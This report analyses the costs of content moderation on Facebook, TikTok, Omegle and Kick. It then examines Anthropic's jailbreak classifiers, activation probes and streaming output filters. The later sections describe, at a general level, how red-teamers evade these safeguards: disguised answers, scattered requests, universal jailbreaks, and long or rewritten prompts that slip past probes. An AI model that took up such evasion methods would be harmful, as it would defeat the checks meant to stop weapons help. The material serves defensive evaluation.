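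The first of these totals, $13 billion, comes from *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021). It is about 4% of Facebook's revenue from the start of 2017 to the middle of 2021, which was about $308 billion.

Moderators account for only part of that. Facebook had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security in October 2019, but only about 15,000 content reviewers that year. At $40,000 a year each, the reviewers would have cost $600 million, less than 1% of the company's 2019 revenue of $70.7 billion. Facebook could have afforded twice as many. But more reviewers would not have stopped the Christchurch broadcast, because the video wasn't flagged for review while it was live.

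TikTok's figure is vaguer. Its chief executive, Shou Chew, told US senators in January 2024 that the company would spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety, according to Allwork.Space. TikTok gave the same annual amount in July 2025, but Asia Business Daily's *Global Head of Trust and Safety Briefing* says the money is for protecting teenage users and supporting creators. TikTok does not publish its revenue, so the table can only give a range.

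TikTok's staff numbers suggest that most of its budget went on people. Its *Terms of Service Report* for the last quarter of 2023, filed under a California law, counted more than 40,000 trust and safety professionals. Dividing $2 billion among 40,000 people gives $50,000 each, and that assumes nothing was spent on software.

Roblox, a games platform popular with children, reports trust and safety spending in the same line of its accounts as infrastructure. The 31% is therefore an upper limit, and moderation's true share is probably far lower. The share also depends on whether it is measured against revenue or bookings (roughly, what players spent in the year). Roblox spreads players' purchases over time when it counts revenue, so in 2025 it had revenue of $4.9 billion but bookings of $6.8 billion, according to Game Industry Library. Any cost is 28% smaller as a share of bookings than as a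 share of revenue.

Roblox's managers warned in late 2025 that losses would grow because of safety work, payments to developers, legal disputes and cloud computing. Covering Companies' *In its third quarter earnings Roblox's continues to grow its user base* (2025) reported that the shares fell by more than 15%. Because the warning gave four causes, the fall is weak evidence of what investors think of safety spending. Roblox was not short of money in 2025. Despite a net loss of $1.07 billion, its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, more than doubled to $1.35 billion.

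YouTube and Twitch belong to Alphabet and Amazon, which do not list safety spending for either service in their accounts.

### Replacing moderators with software

TikTok has repeatedly cut moderation jobs while giving more of the work to software. In October 2024 it laid off 500 people in Malaysia, most of them in content management, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators*. OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents and hazards, covers further cuts in February 2025. In July 2025 TikTok workers in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace their trust and safety team of about 150 with software and outside contractors.

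The total number of jobs lost is unknown. The earlier filing listed more than 40,000 trust and safety professionals, but TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2025 mentions only "thousands." TikTok would have had little reason to drop the number if it had kept its staff, though "thousands" could still mean 40,000.

A single round of cuts saves little compared with the whole budget. If each of the 500 jobs in Malaysia cost $50,000 a year, which is probably too high for that country, the company saved $25 million a year, or just over 1% of the $2 billion budget. At the same cost per job, replacing half of a 40,000-person workforce would save up to $1 billion a year.

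TikTok's main evidence that software can moderate content is the share of removals that software handles. That share rose from 80% in 2024 to 87% in the second quarter of 2025, when TikTok removed about 189 million videos, 163.9 million of them automatically, according to figures published by Khusoko.

These percentages cover only the videos that TikTok removed. They leave out the violating videos that stayed up, so they don't measure accuracy. They can also rise because there are fewer moderators. Suppose software removes 80 videos and people remove 20, so the automated share is 80%. If the company dismisses half its moderators and the rest remove only 10, the share rises to 89%, even though the platform catches fewer violations.

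In a post about its August 2025 EU transparency report, TikTok (2025) described its enforcement as "consistently accurate". Among the improvements it listed, the median time to answer government orders fell from six hours to three, and the median for reports from trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports get priority under EU law) fell by 20 hours. Faster responses are useful, but they don't show whether the decisions were right.

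The workers' objection is stronger for live video than for uploads. The classifier described by TikTok's engineers missed about a third of violating clips even at 80% precision. Human review can also fail, as it did in the self-harm broadcast of August 2026. A fair test would run the same streams through the old and new arrangements and count the misses and false alarms of each. TikTok has published no such comparison.

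In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, instead cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations and relied more on user reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* attributes the change to mistakes, since overly broad enforcement penalizes too many people who don't deserve it.

Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* also reports fewer mistaken removals and about the same amount of rule-breaking content in most areas.

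If that is right, Meta gave up little by removing less, and many of the earlier removals may have been wrong. But Meta had narrowed its rules on hateful content in January 2025. Some posts that counted as violations in 2024 were allowed in 2025, so removals could fall and the measured amount of rule-breaking could stay level even if users saw more abuse. The published totals don't distinguish between the two effects.

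Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 notes that the company has since started to publish data on precision. The data are more informative than a count of removals, but they leave out recall, which Meta's change of policy probably lowered.

### Omegle and the cost of private video chat

Omegle paired strangers at random for private text or video chats and did not require an account. Leif K-Brooks created it at his parents' home when he was 18, according to Silicon Republic, and ran it from 2009 until he closed it in November 2023. *Omegle video chat platform shuts down after abuse claims* (Camino Gonzalez, 2023) reported that the site was particularly popular with teenagers and children, and that critics accused it of becoming a breeding ground for child abuse.

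According to The Mary Sue, K-Brooks acknowledged in his farewell letter that people had used the site for "unspeakably heinous crimes", but he defended its monitoring. The site used both software and human moderators.

Several defences that other platforms use were weak on Omegle. There were no bystanders to report abuse, and a child might not recognize it or might be afraid to say anything. Omegle had no accounts, so it could not require a minimum number of followers or a clean record, and a banned user could try to return from another connection.

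Private chat is also expensive to check, because each video has only one viewer. On the assumptions used for TikTok above, software and the review of its false alarms cost about 9 cents per hour of video. For a broadcast with 1,000 viewers, that is less than a hundredth of a cent per viewer. On a site like Omegle, it is 9 cents for every hour a user spends in video chat. A million user-hours a day would cost about $33 million a year, of which about $220,000 would be for the classifier and the rest for reviewers. AI chatbots have the same disadvantage, because each reply usually has only one reader.

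A random chat service could avoid much of the human review by letting software end flagged chats automatically. A false alarm does little harm, because the user can meet another stranger within seconds. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20-second clips, a user would lose a chat about once every five and a half hours of chatting.

That could work for nudity, which is visible in a single frame. It would be much less effective against an adult who befriends a child in an ordinary-looking conversation and then continues it on another service. A more direct remedy would be to stop pairing adults with children, but that requires checking ages, and many people came to Omegle because it was anonymous.

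Omegle was sued over this design before it closed. The plaintiff, known as A.M., was a victim of sextortion (blackmail involving sexual images) whom a man had exploited through Omegle when she was a child. In 2022, a federal judge in Oregon let her case continue despite Section 230 because it concerned how Omegle had designed its service to pair children with adults, not what users had posted.

Lawfare reports that Carrie Goldberg, one of A.M.'s lawyers, said closing the site was a condition of the settlement. K-Brooks did not mention this in his original letter, which Boing Boing's *Anonymous chat site Omegle closes down* (2023) quotes at length. He wrote instead that "the stress and expense of this fight", added to those of running the site and combating its misuse, had become too much. He said operating Omegle was "no longer sustainable, financially nor psychologically", and that he didn't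 want "a heart attack in my 30s".

Both explanations may be true, since an expensive lawsuit is a reason to settle. About a week later, K-Brooks added a line thanking A.M. "for opening my eyes to the human cost of Omegle" and linked to a court filing. This addition supports Goldberg's account. Chappell (2023) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that K-Brooks also complained of a "constant barrage of attacks" on communication services and thought only closure would satisfy his critics.

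The letter is therefore weak evidence that moderation was too expensive, because it gives no amounts and combines moderation with legal and ordinary running costs. The personal burden is easier to believe, since a large company can divide lawsuits, abuse reports and public criticism among thousands of employees, whereas at Omegle much of this fell on the founder. Some of the expense came from harm that the site had failed to prevent, so spending less on moderation would not necessarily have reduced its total costs.

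### What Kick knew before Jean Pormanove died

Raphaël Graven, a 46-year-old Frenchman who streamed under the name Jean Pormanove, died on 18 August 2025, about 300 hours into a broadcast on Kick, an Australian streaming platform. For months, other performers had hit and humiliated him on the channel while viewers watched. He died in his sleep, and the post-mortem found that neither trauma nor another person had killed him, according to The Sun Malaysia's *France regulator cannot block dead streamer's channel on foreign platform*.

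The abuse had been public knowledge for eight months. The French news site Mediapart published an investigation of the channel in December 2024, and prosecutors in Nice opened an inquiry into group violence against vulnerable people. The French government recounted this in its reply to Dive's parliamentary question, *Responsabilisation des plateformes sur le décès de Jean Pormanove*. A Paris court later found that Kick had known about problematic content on the channel since at least December 2024 (Blocman, 2026, *Death of live streamer on kick.com*). Kick's procedures had not stopped that content from reappearing.

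Facebook and Twitch took minutes to respond to the livestreamed shootings because they did not know what was happening. The broadcasts on Kick went on for months even though the company knew about them.

Kick could point out that the authorities had not stopped the channel either. According to CJR, a magazine about journalism, the participants, including Graven, told investigators that nobody was committing a crime. The two main performers later said that they had scripted and partly staged the violence and that Graven had consented to everything.

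The scenes would therefore have been harder for a moderator to judge than a shooting. But a platform can enforce its own rules without proving a crime, and Kick's rules already banned some violent content. The Paris court also noted that the channel had not presented the scenes to viewers as fiction. One of the people shown, known as Coudoux, appeared to be disabled and under guardianship.

### What French authorities and Kick have done since

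French regulators could do little at first. EU law requires a foreign platform to name a legal representative in a member state, and Germany's network regulator had formally asked Kick to do so in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Jean Pormanove Streamer Affair*. Kick named one in Malta two days after Graven's death, but the Malta Communications Authority said it had received no notification and learned of the appointment from a change to Kick's website.

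Arcom, the French media regulator, asked Kick how many resources it devoted to moderating French-language content and how it had handled the channel (Digital Policy Alert, *Regulatory Authority for Audiovisual and Digital Communication opened investigation into content moderation*). Kick's answer is not public. Two days after asking, Arcom condemned the platform for unblocking the channel after the death (also recorded by Digital Policy Alert).

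Clara Chappaz, then France's digital minister, said that Kick "did not do everything possible" to stop dangerous broadcasts. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Kick promised to cooperate with investigators and could be fined up to A$49.5 million in Australia. Kick also accused the French government of spreading "false narratives" (Bennett, 2025).

The government asked the Paris court to block the whole site in France for six months. The court refused in December 2025 but ordered Kick to keep the channel offline and to remove any rebroadcast of the abuse that came to its attention, with a penalty of €10,000 for each breach.

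One reason for the refusal was that illegal material made up less than 1% of the platform's content, according to the court's summary, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025). Blocman's fuller account shows that this figure refers to the share of French-language content on this one channel, because the government had not proved that other channels broke the law. The figure is not a measured base rate for Kick, since nobody had sampled Kick's streams and counted the violations.

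The criminal case against the company is more serious. In August 2025, Paris prosecutors began investigating whether Kick had knowingly provided an illegal service and whether it had failed to report risks to people's lives, as EU law requires. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of €1 million, according to the prosecutors' announcement (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Kick's managers agreed on a date for questioning but did not appear. In January 2026, the prosecutors opened a full judicial investigation and requested arrest warrants (Parquet de Paris, 2026).

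In August 2026 a court in Nice convicted the two performers, Safine Hamadi and Owen Cenazandotti, of violence and incitement to hatred. They received suspended prison sentences of 18 months and two years, and fines of €5,000 and €15,000. The court acquitted them of exploiting Graven's psychological frailty, because he had told police he consented, according to a defence lawyer quoted in CP24's *French men get suspended jail sentences over livestreamed death* (2026). Kick said the ruling concerned only two individual creators. The investigation of the company was still open in September.

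### Why cost does not explain Kick's inaction

CJR reported that an on-screen counter showed the stream had raised more than $40,000 by the time Graven died. A moderator paid $15 an hour could have watched the whole 300-hour broadcast for $4,500. At China's minimum of one moderator for every 50 channels, the broadcast would have taken six hours of a moderator's time, which would have cost $90.

Most of that money did not go to Kick, however, which advertises that it keeps only 5% of subscription income. If the entire $40,000 came from subscriptions, Kick's share was about $2,000, too little to pay for constant watching but more than enough for an occasional check.

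Mediapart had already found the channel, so Kick did not need to pay anyone to look for it and could have closed it with one decision. Appointing a European representative was also a small expense for an international company, yet Kick did it only after Graven's death, seven months after the German request. Unwillingness explains these delays better than a lack of money does.

The performers had a financial reason to continue. Viewers paid partly because the performers promised more extreme stunts, and the Paris court found that the channel encouraged its audience to pay for more violence. Prosecutors said that Graven netted about €265,000 from his streams between 2021 and 2025.

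Kick's incentives are less clear. It keeps only a small share of subscription revenue, which suggests it had little to gain directly from any one channel. But a new platform needs popular streamers to attract viewers from larger rivals, and the online casino Stake, which backs Kick, may value a large audience for other reasons. Based on payments they have traced, prosecutors also suspect that Kick and its managers funded the channel directly. If they are right, the company was paying for broadcasts its moderators should have stopped, and a bigger moderation budget would probably have made no difference.

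Kick has since tightened its moderation rules and introduced age checks, according to *Ha valaki élő adásban hal meg, kié a felelősség?* (Horváth, 2026). The group around the channel started again on Twitch with other performers. After more scenes of suspected violence, police searched the studio, seized equipment and opened a new investigation.

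## Anthropic's classifiers: from 23.7% extra compute to about 1%

Anthropic reported that its January 2025 system for checking conversations with its AI models added 23.7% to the compute needed to run them. A year later, its researchers had cut this to about 1%, mainly by sending only a small share of conversations to a compute-intensive classifier.

Both systems are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse to give such help, but a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around that training, sometimes succeeds. The classifiers are mainly a defence against universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Making one of these weapons takes many steps, so a single leaked answer is much less useful to a novice than a method that gets nearly every question answered.

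### The 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers used together. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it, producing a new score after every token. When a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

The "constitution" in the title is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model used the list to write harmful and harmless examples, and the researchers varied them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak methods. Generating examples avoided the shortage of real ones that Facebook had with shootings. It also lets Anthropic change the rules by editing the list and generating new examples.

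The first version was far too strict for ordinary use and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The company paid outsiders to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. By the researchers' estimate, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty programme had found one, presumably in another round of testing.

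The second, more practical version used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A classifier that reads an unfinished answer can act too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, and in 117 cases the classifier stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared. During the red-teaming, a software error made the delay worse by letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens, about 96 words, after a flag. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

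### Where the 23.7% comes from

The researchers calculated the overhead from Anthropic's per-token prices. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The prompts are probably long because they include attached documents and earlier messages.

overhead = cost of the tokens the classifiers process ÷ cost of the tokens the guarded model processes

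Suppose the guarded model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and the classifiers cost $0.80 per million read. The model then costs 6.7 cents per conversation and the classifiers 1.6 cents, an overhead of 23.8%. The assumed prices are probably close to those the researchers used, since the reported overhead was 23.7%.

About 97% of the classifiers' cost comes from reading prompts, so the overhead depends heavily on how people use the model. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the overhead would be only 9% at the same prices, because more of the guarded model's cost would come from writing, which costs more per token than reading.

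Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system, which several of them had helped build. The company pays the overhead on every conversation, though hardly any concern weapons. A 0.38-percentage-point rise in the refusal rate also means 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, and nearly all of those users probably asked for something harmless.

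### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The researchers' first change increased the system's compute use. Further testing had shown that attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. The answer classifier was not given the prompt, so it could miss these disguised answers.

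These tricks also make the model under attack less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with another. An attacker would therefore get worse help, but the gap between the two methods suggests that somebody could find a third that lowers accuracy less.

The replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in the context of that prompt. In Anthropic's comparison, it uses 50% more compute than the old design. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the increase to using a Haiku-sized model on the answers instead of a smaller one. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 token counts, in which answers made up only 3% of the text. Perhaps the newer traffic had longer answers, or checking them in batches added work.

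The table compares this design with the two that followed. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
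| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with an activation probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

### What a cascade costs

The next step was a cascade, which put an exchange classifier that uses little compute in front of a more accurate one. Since the first classifier only escalates exchanges to the second and never refuses them, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

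The cost formula is the same as for a cascade on live video. Here c1 is the cost of the first check, c2 the cost of the second and e the escalation rate:

cost per exchange = c1 + e × c2

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of the traffic. If running the second classifier on all the traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%, which matches the share in the paper.

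With these numbers, halving the escalation rate to 5% would cut total compute by only 12%, whereas halving the first stage's compute would cut it by 38%. The researchers therefore had good reason to look for a first stage that used less compute.

The activation probe, described below, uses almost no compute of its own. It escalated 5.5% of the traffic, so the compute per exchange fell from 0.43 to 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth as much. An eighth of 27.8 is 3.5, the figure in the table. The exchange classifier's figure of 150 is about 43 times as large.

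The formula explains only part of the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8. A cascade that uses 0.43 times the compute of its second stage saves 57%, but the actual saving was 81%. The rest came from building the classifiers on newer models and running them more efficiently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the updated second-stage classifier used a third of the compute of the old exchange classifier, which would put it at 50 on the scale and the cascade at about 22. The table's figure of 27.8 for the cascade implies a second stage at about 64. This discrepancy is too small to change the overall conclusion.

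Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the classifiers' total compute is more sensitive to unusual traffic. If a wave of suspicious prompts doubled the probe's escalation rate to 11%, the total would double too. In the earlier cascade, doubling the rate from 10% to 20% would have raised the total by only 23%. Even after doubling, the version with the probe would use about a quarter of the compute that the earlier cascade uses on a normal day.

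Multiplying the original 23.7% by 0.035 gives an overhead of 0.8%. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The company tested the system on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gives no percentage for that one. The overhead is a ratio, so it depends on the price of the model under guard:

overhead ≈ e × (cost of the second-stage classifier ÷ cost of the guarded model)

At a 5.5% escalation rate, a classifier that uses a fifth as much compute as the guarded model adds 1.1%. One that uses half as much adds 2.8%. A company that guards a small model will therefore find it harder to keep the extra compute to 1%.

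### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The computer normally discards them afterwards. An activation probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful.

At token t, the probe calculates:

probability of harm = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

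Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers, joined end to end. W is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) then turns the sum into a probability. The probe scores one token at a time, but the activations also reflect the text before it, because the guarded model has already processed that text.

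In the paper's example, the guarded model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The calculation uses one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the researchers smooth them. In training, they average the scores over 16 tokens before applying σ. Suppose harmless tokens usually score −4, but one scores 6. On its own, that token would get a 99.8% probability of harm. Averaging it with 15 ordinary tokens gives a score of −3.4, which lowers the probability to about 3%.

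Smoothing also delays detection a little. If every token in a harmful passage scores 3, the average doesn't pass 50% until the tenth harmful token, after seven or eight words. In operation, the probe uses a running average instead, because it needs to store only one number:

new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds to new scores.

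Training a probe that reads token by token is also difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those high scores too. The researchers therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(smoothed score ÷ τ), where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A low score on the harmless opening then adds little to the total error, but a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Probes trained with both smoothing and weighting let the fewest attacks through, and those trained with neither let through the most.

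The researchers compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, after setting each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which was nearly as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller classifier that costs a third as much.

The final system uses both the probe and the Haiku classifier, because they tend to make different mistakes. Once the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines their scores:

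final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

On the recorded attacks, an equal mix of the two caught more than either alone. The second stage also helps limit false alarms, because the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions.

### How strong the evidence is

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak, for which Anthropic offered up to $35,000.

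One vulnerability is too few to show that the final system is safer than the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts. Even at the original design's rate, which would have given an average of 3.7, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. Real attempts are probably less independent. Participants averaged 114 an hour, so many attempts were presumably automated variations on the same idea.

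The three newer systems together provide better evidence. Red-teamers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, less than half the rate for the old design. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

Although no universal jailbreak has been reported for the newer system, someone could still find one. Nobody in the bounty programme found one that drew fully detailed answers from the earlier cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

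The refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million requests, comes from a month-long trial in December 2025. The researchers ran the classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that the software records what it would have done without acting on it.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% fall from the original system, which is correct from a starting point of 0.38%. But the table in the 2026 paper gives the old design a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the fall 32%. The two figures measure different things. The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, using classifiers that screened for chemical weapons content. The 0.073% figure is the share of all production traffic refused in the first week of use, by a later version with broader coverage and its own thresholds.

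The lower starting figure is probably the fairer one, since it comes from the same paper and is based on much more traffic. By that measure, the newest system's main advantage is that it uses less compute. It refuses slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the earlier cascade (0.036%).

Anthropic calls these refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines the figure simply as the proportion of queries refused. Nobody has published how many of the refusals were justified. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a weapon and the system caught them all, only 10 of every 500 refusals would be correct, a precision of 2%. That may be acceptable for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but it would be hard to defend for a minor offence.

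### What other studies of probes have found

An earlier Anthropic study had pointed towards this design. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to detect prompts about biological weapons with little extra compute. A probe assumed to use 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2%. A copy of the guarded model's last layer, retrained as a classifier and assumed to use 4.25%, did about as well as a separate model that used 25%.

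They then used these low-compute methods as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-sized model as the second. This reduced compute by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. For example, if the probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute and escalates 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier that uses as much compute as the guarded model, the formula gives a total of 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%.

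The compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. The study also covered only prompts, and its attackers had been working against other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do worse against direct attacks, and that an attacker who fooled the weak first stage would never face the strong second one. The 2026 red-teaming partly addresses this concern, because participants attacked the complete system, but it did not test the probe by itself.

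Google DeepMind has tried using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for the same check. Their work led Google to use such probes in its public Gemini services.

The best results came from a cascade, in which a probe screens every prompt and escalates some to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, that implies it escalated about 2% of prompts. Escalating 8% reduced errors further. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

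Kramár and colleagues found that very long prompts can defeat a simple probe. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary program code. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt, so it barely affects the result when a probe averages over the whole text. Such a probe missed 99% of the harmful long prompts. The researchers' preferred version, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed only 3%. A long text gives this version more chances to raise a false alarm, but it flagged just 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

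Probes did worse when a language model rewrote harmful requests to hide their purpose. The preferred probe missed 42% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal signals than over its output. Google's result is a reason to be cautious about that argument, although the two companies used different probes and studied different subjects.

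Other developers also use probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews the material.

### Why a nearly free check can still cost something

Counting operations can understate a probe's overhead in practice. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) measured a probe's effect on a working system. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, while the company's language model, Beam, uses about 23 billion for each token, so the probe should add less than 0.002% to the arithmetic.

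With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four graphics processors as Beam cut the system's output by 4.8%. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Much of the loss probably came from coordinating the probe with Beam, because the software held each token back until the probe had scored it.

Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the system then needed five processors instead of four. Output per processor fell by about 20%, so sharing processors was much more efficient unless the fifth had other work to do.

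Anthropic's paper treats the probe's overhead as effectively zero. If Anthropic's systems lost as much output as Reflection AI's did, the probe would add several times more overhead than the second-stage classifier, and the total would be nearer 6% than 1%. Anthropic may well run its probe more efficiently, but it has not published a comparable measurement.

Reflection AI's results also show why a probe usually needs a second stage. Alfano and colleagues divided recorded sessions into short passages and labelled each one. With the threshold set to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 73%. With the limit at 1%, the probe caught only 65%. The harmless sessions in this test were deliberately difficult, and on ordinary programming sessions the probe flagged only 0.56% at the 5% setting. That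 is still about eleven times Anthropic's refusal rate. A company that acted on the probe alone would either interrupt more harmless sessions or miss more harmful passages.

### Who can use a probe, and for what

A probe requires access to the guarded model's activations. The company that runs the model has this access, and so does anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. Outside auditors and businesses that buy answers from another company's model normally receive only the text, so they would have to pay for a separate classifier. A probe's weights are also specific to one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. A separate text classifier can guard several models without retraining.

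The low compute use also depends on narrow subject matter. Anthropic's classifiers screen for weapons that could cause mass casualties, and the probes from Google and Reflection AI screen for cyberattacks. A platform like TikTok or Twitch has rules on dozens of subjects, including harassment, fraud and self-harm. Each extra probe would add little compute itself, but it would escalate some harmless exchanges. If ten probes each sent a different 5.5% of the traffic to a second-stage classifier, that classifier would have to process 55% of all traffic. Compute per exchange would rise from 0.055 to 0.55, more than Anthropic's earlier cascade used. Overlap between the subjects would reduce this, as would stricter thresholds, though stricter thresholds would also miss more harmful exchanges.

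## Filters for streamed text: hold the output or check it afterwards

A business that receives only a model's text can't run an activation probe, but its cloud provider can filter the text while the model is still writing. The provider can hold each chunk until a classifier has checked it, much like a broadcast delay for video. Or it can show the text immediately and stop the answer if the classifier flags a problem.

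### The two modes that Microsoft and Amazon offer

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, holds text by default. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service collects a chunk of the answer in a buffer, filters it, and then either releases the whole chunk or blocks it and returns an error. The guide does not give the size of the chunks.

Customers can switch to an "Asynchronous Filter", which sends each token immediately and runs the checks in the background. Microsoft warns that users may then see harmful text that the default mode would have blocked. It guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words or 220 tokens) of the violation. The stream stops at that point, but the customer's software has to remove the text already on the screen.

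In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the opening words one by one before the filter recognizes protected text and ends the stream. The filter's report covers 991 characters, close to the stated limit. Text flagged late may also fall outside Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers.

Amazon offers the same choice on Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default synchronous mode, which holds text until it is scanned, and an asynchronous mode, which may show inappropriate text until the scan finishes. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information such as a phone number, presumably because the user may already have seen it. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists this setting as optional, so a developer who ignores it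 gets the safer synchronous mode.

AWS also says the held mode is more accurate because it scans every chunk before sending it. Scanning first should reduce the amount of harmful text that reaches users, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful text from harmless text.

AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default checking interval of 50 characters, or about eight words, for agents built on Bedrock. A 1,000-character answer would need 20 checks at that setting, but only one if the interval were 1,000 characters. Longer intervals also give the filter more context, but the text arrives in larger blocks.

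Some developers dislike those blocks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page, describes Azure's streaming as slow and "in big chunks". It says users have reported fixing this by switching to the asynchronous filter. Switching makes the text flow smoothly but gives up the protection of the default mode. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants.

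### Why faster models expose more text

If the provider doesn't hold the text, the amount that gets out before a stop follows from a simple formula:

text shown = writing speed × check delay

The delay is the time between the harmful text appearing and the service cutting the stream. Chat models commonly write between 50 and 200 tokens a second, but services that use specialized chips can be much faster. Cerebras, a chip maker, advertised up to 3,000 tokens a second for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B model in August 2025.

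| Writing speed | Shown in 0.1 seconds | Shown in 1 second | Shown in 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 5 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
| 200 | 20 | 200 | 800 |
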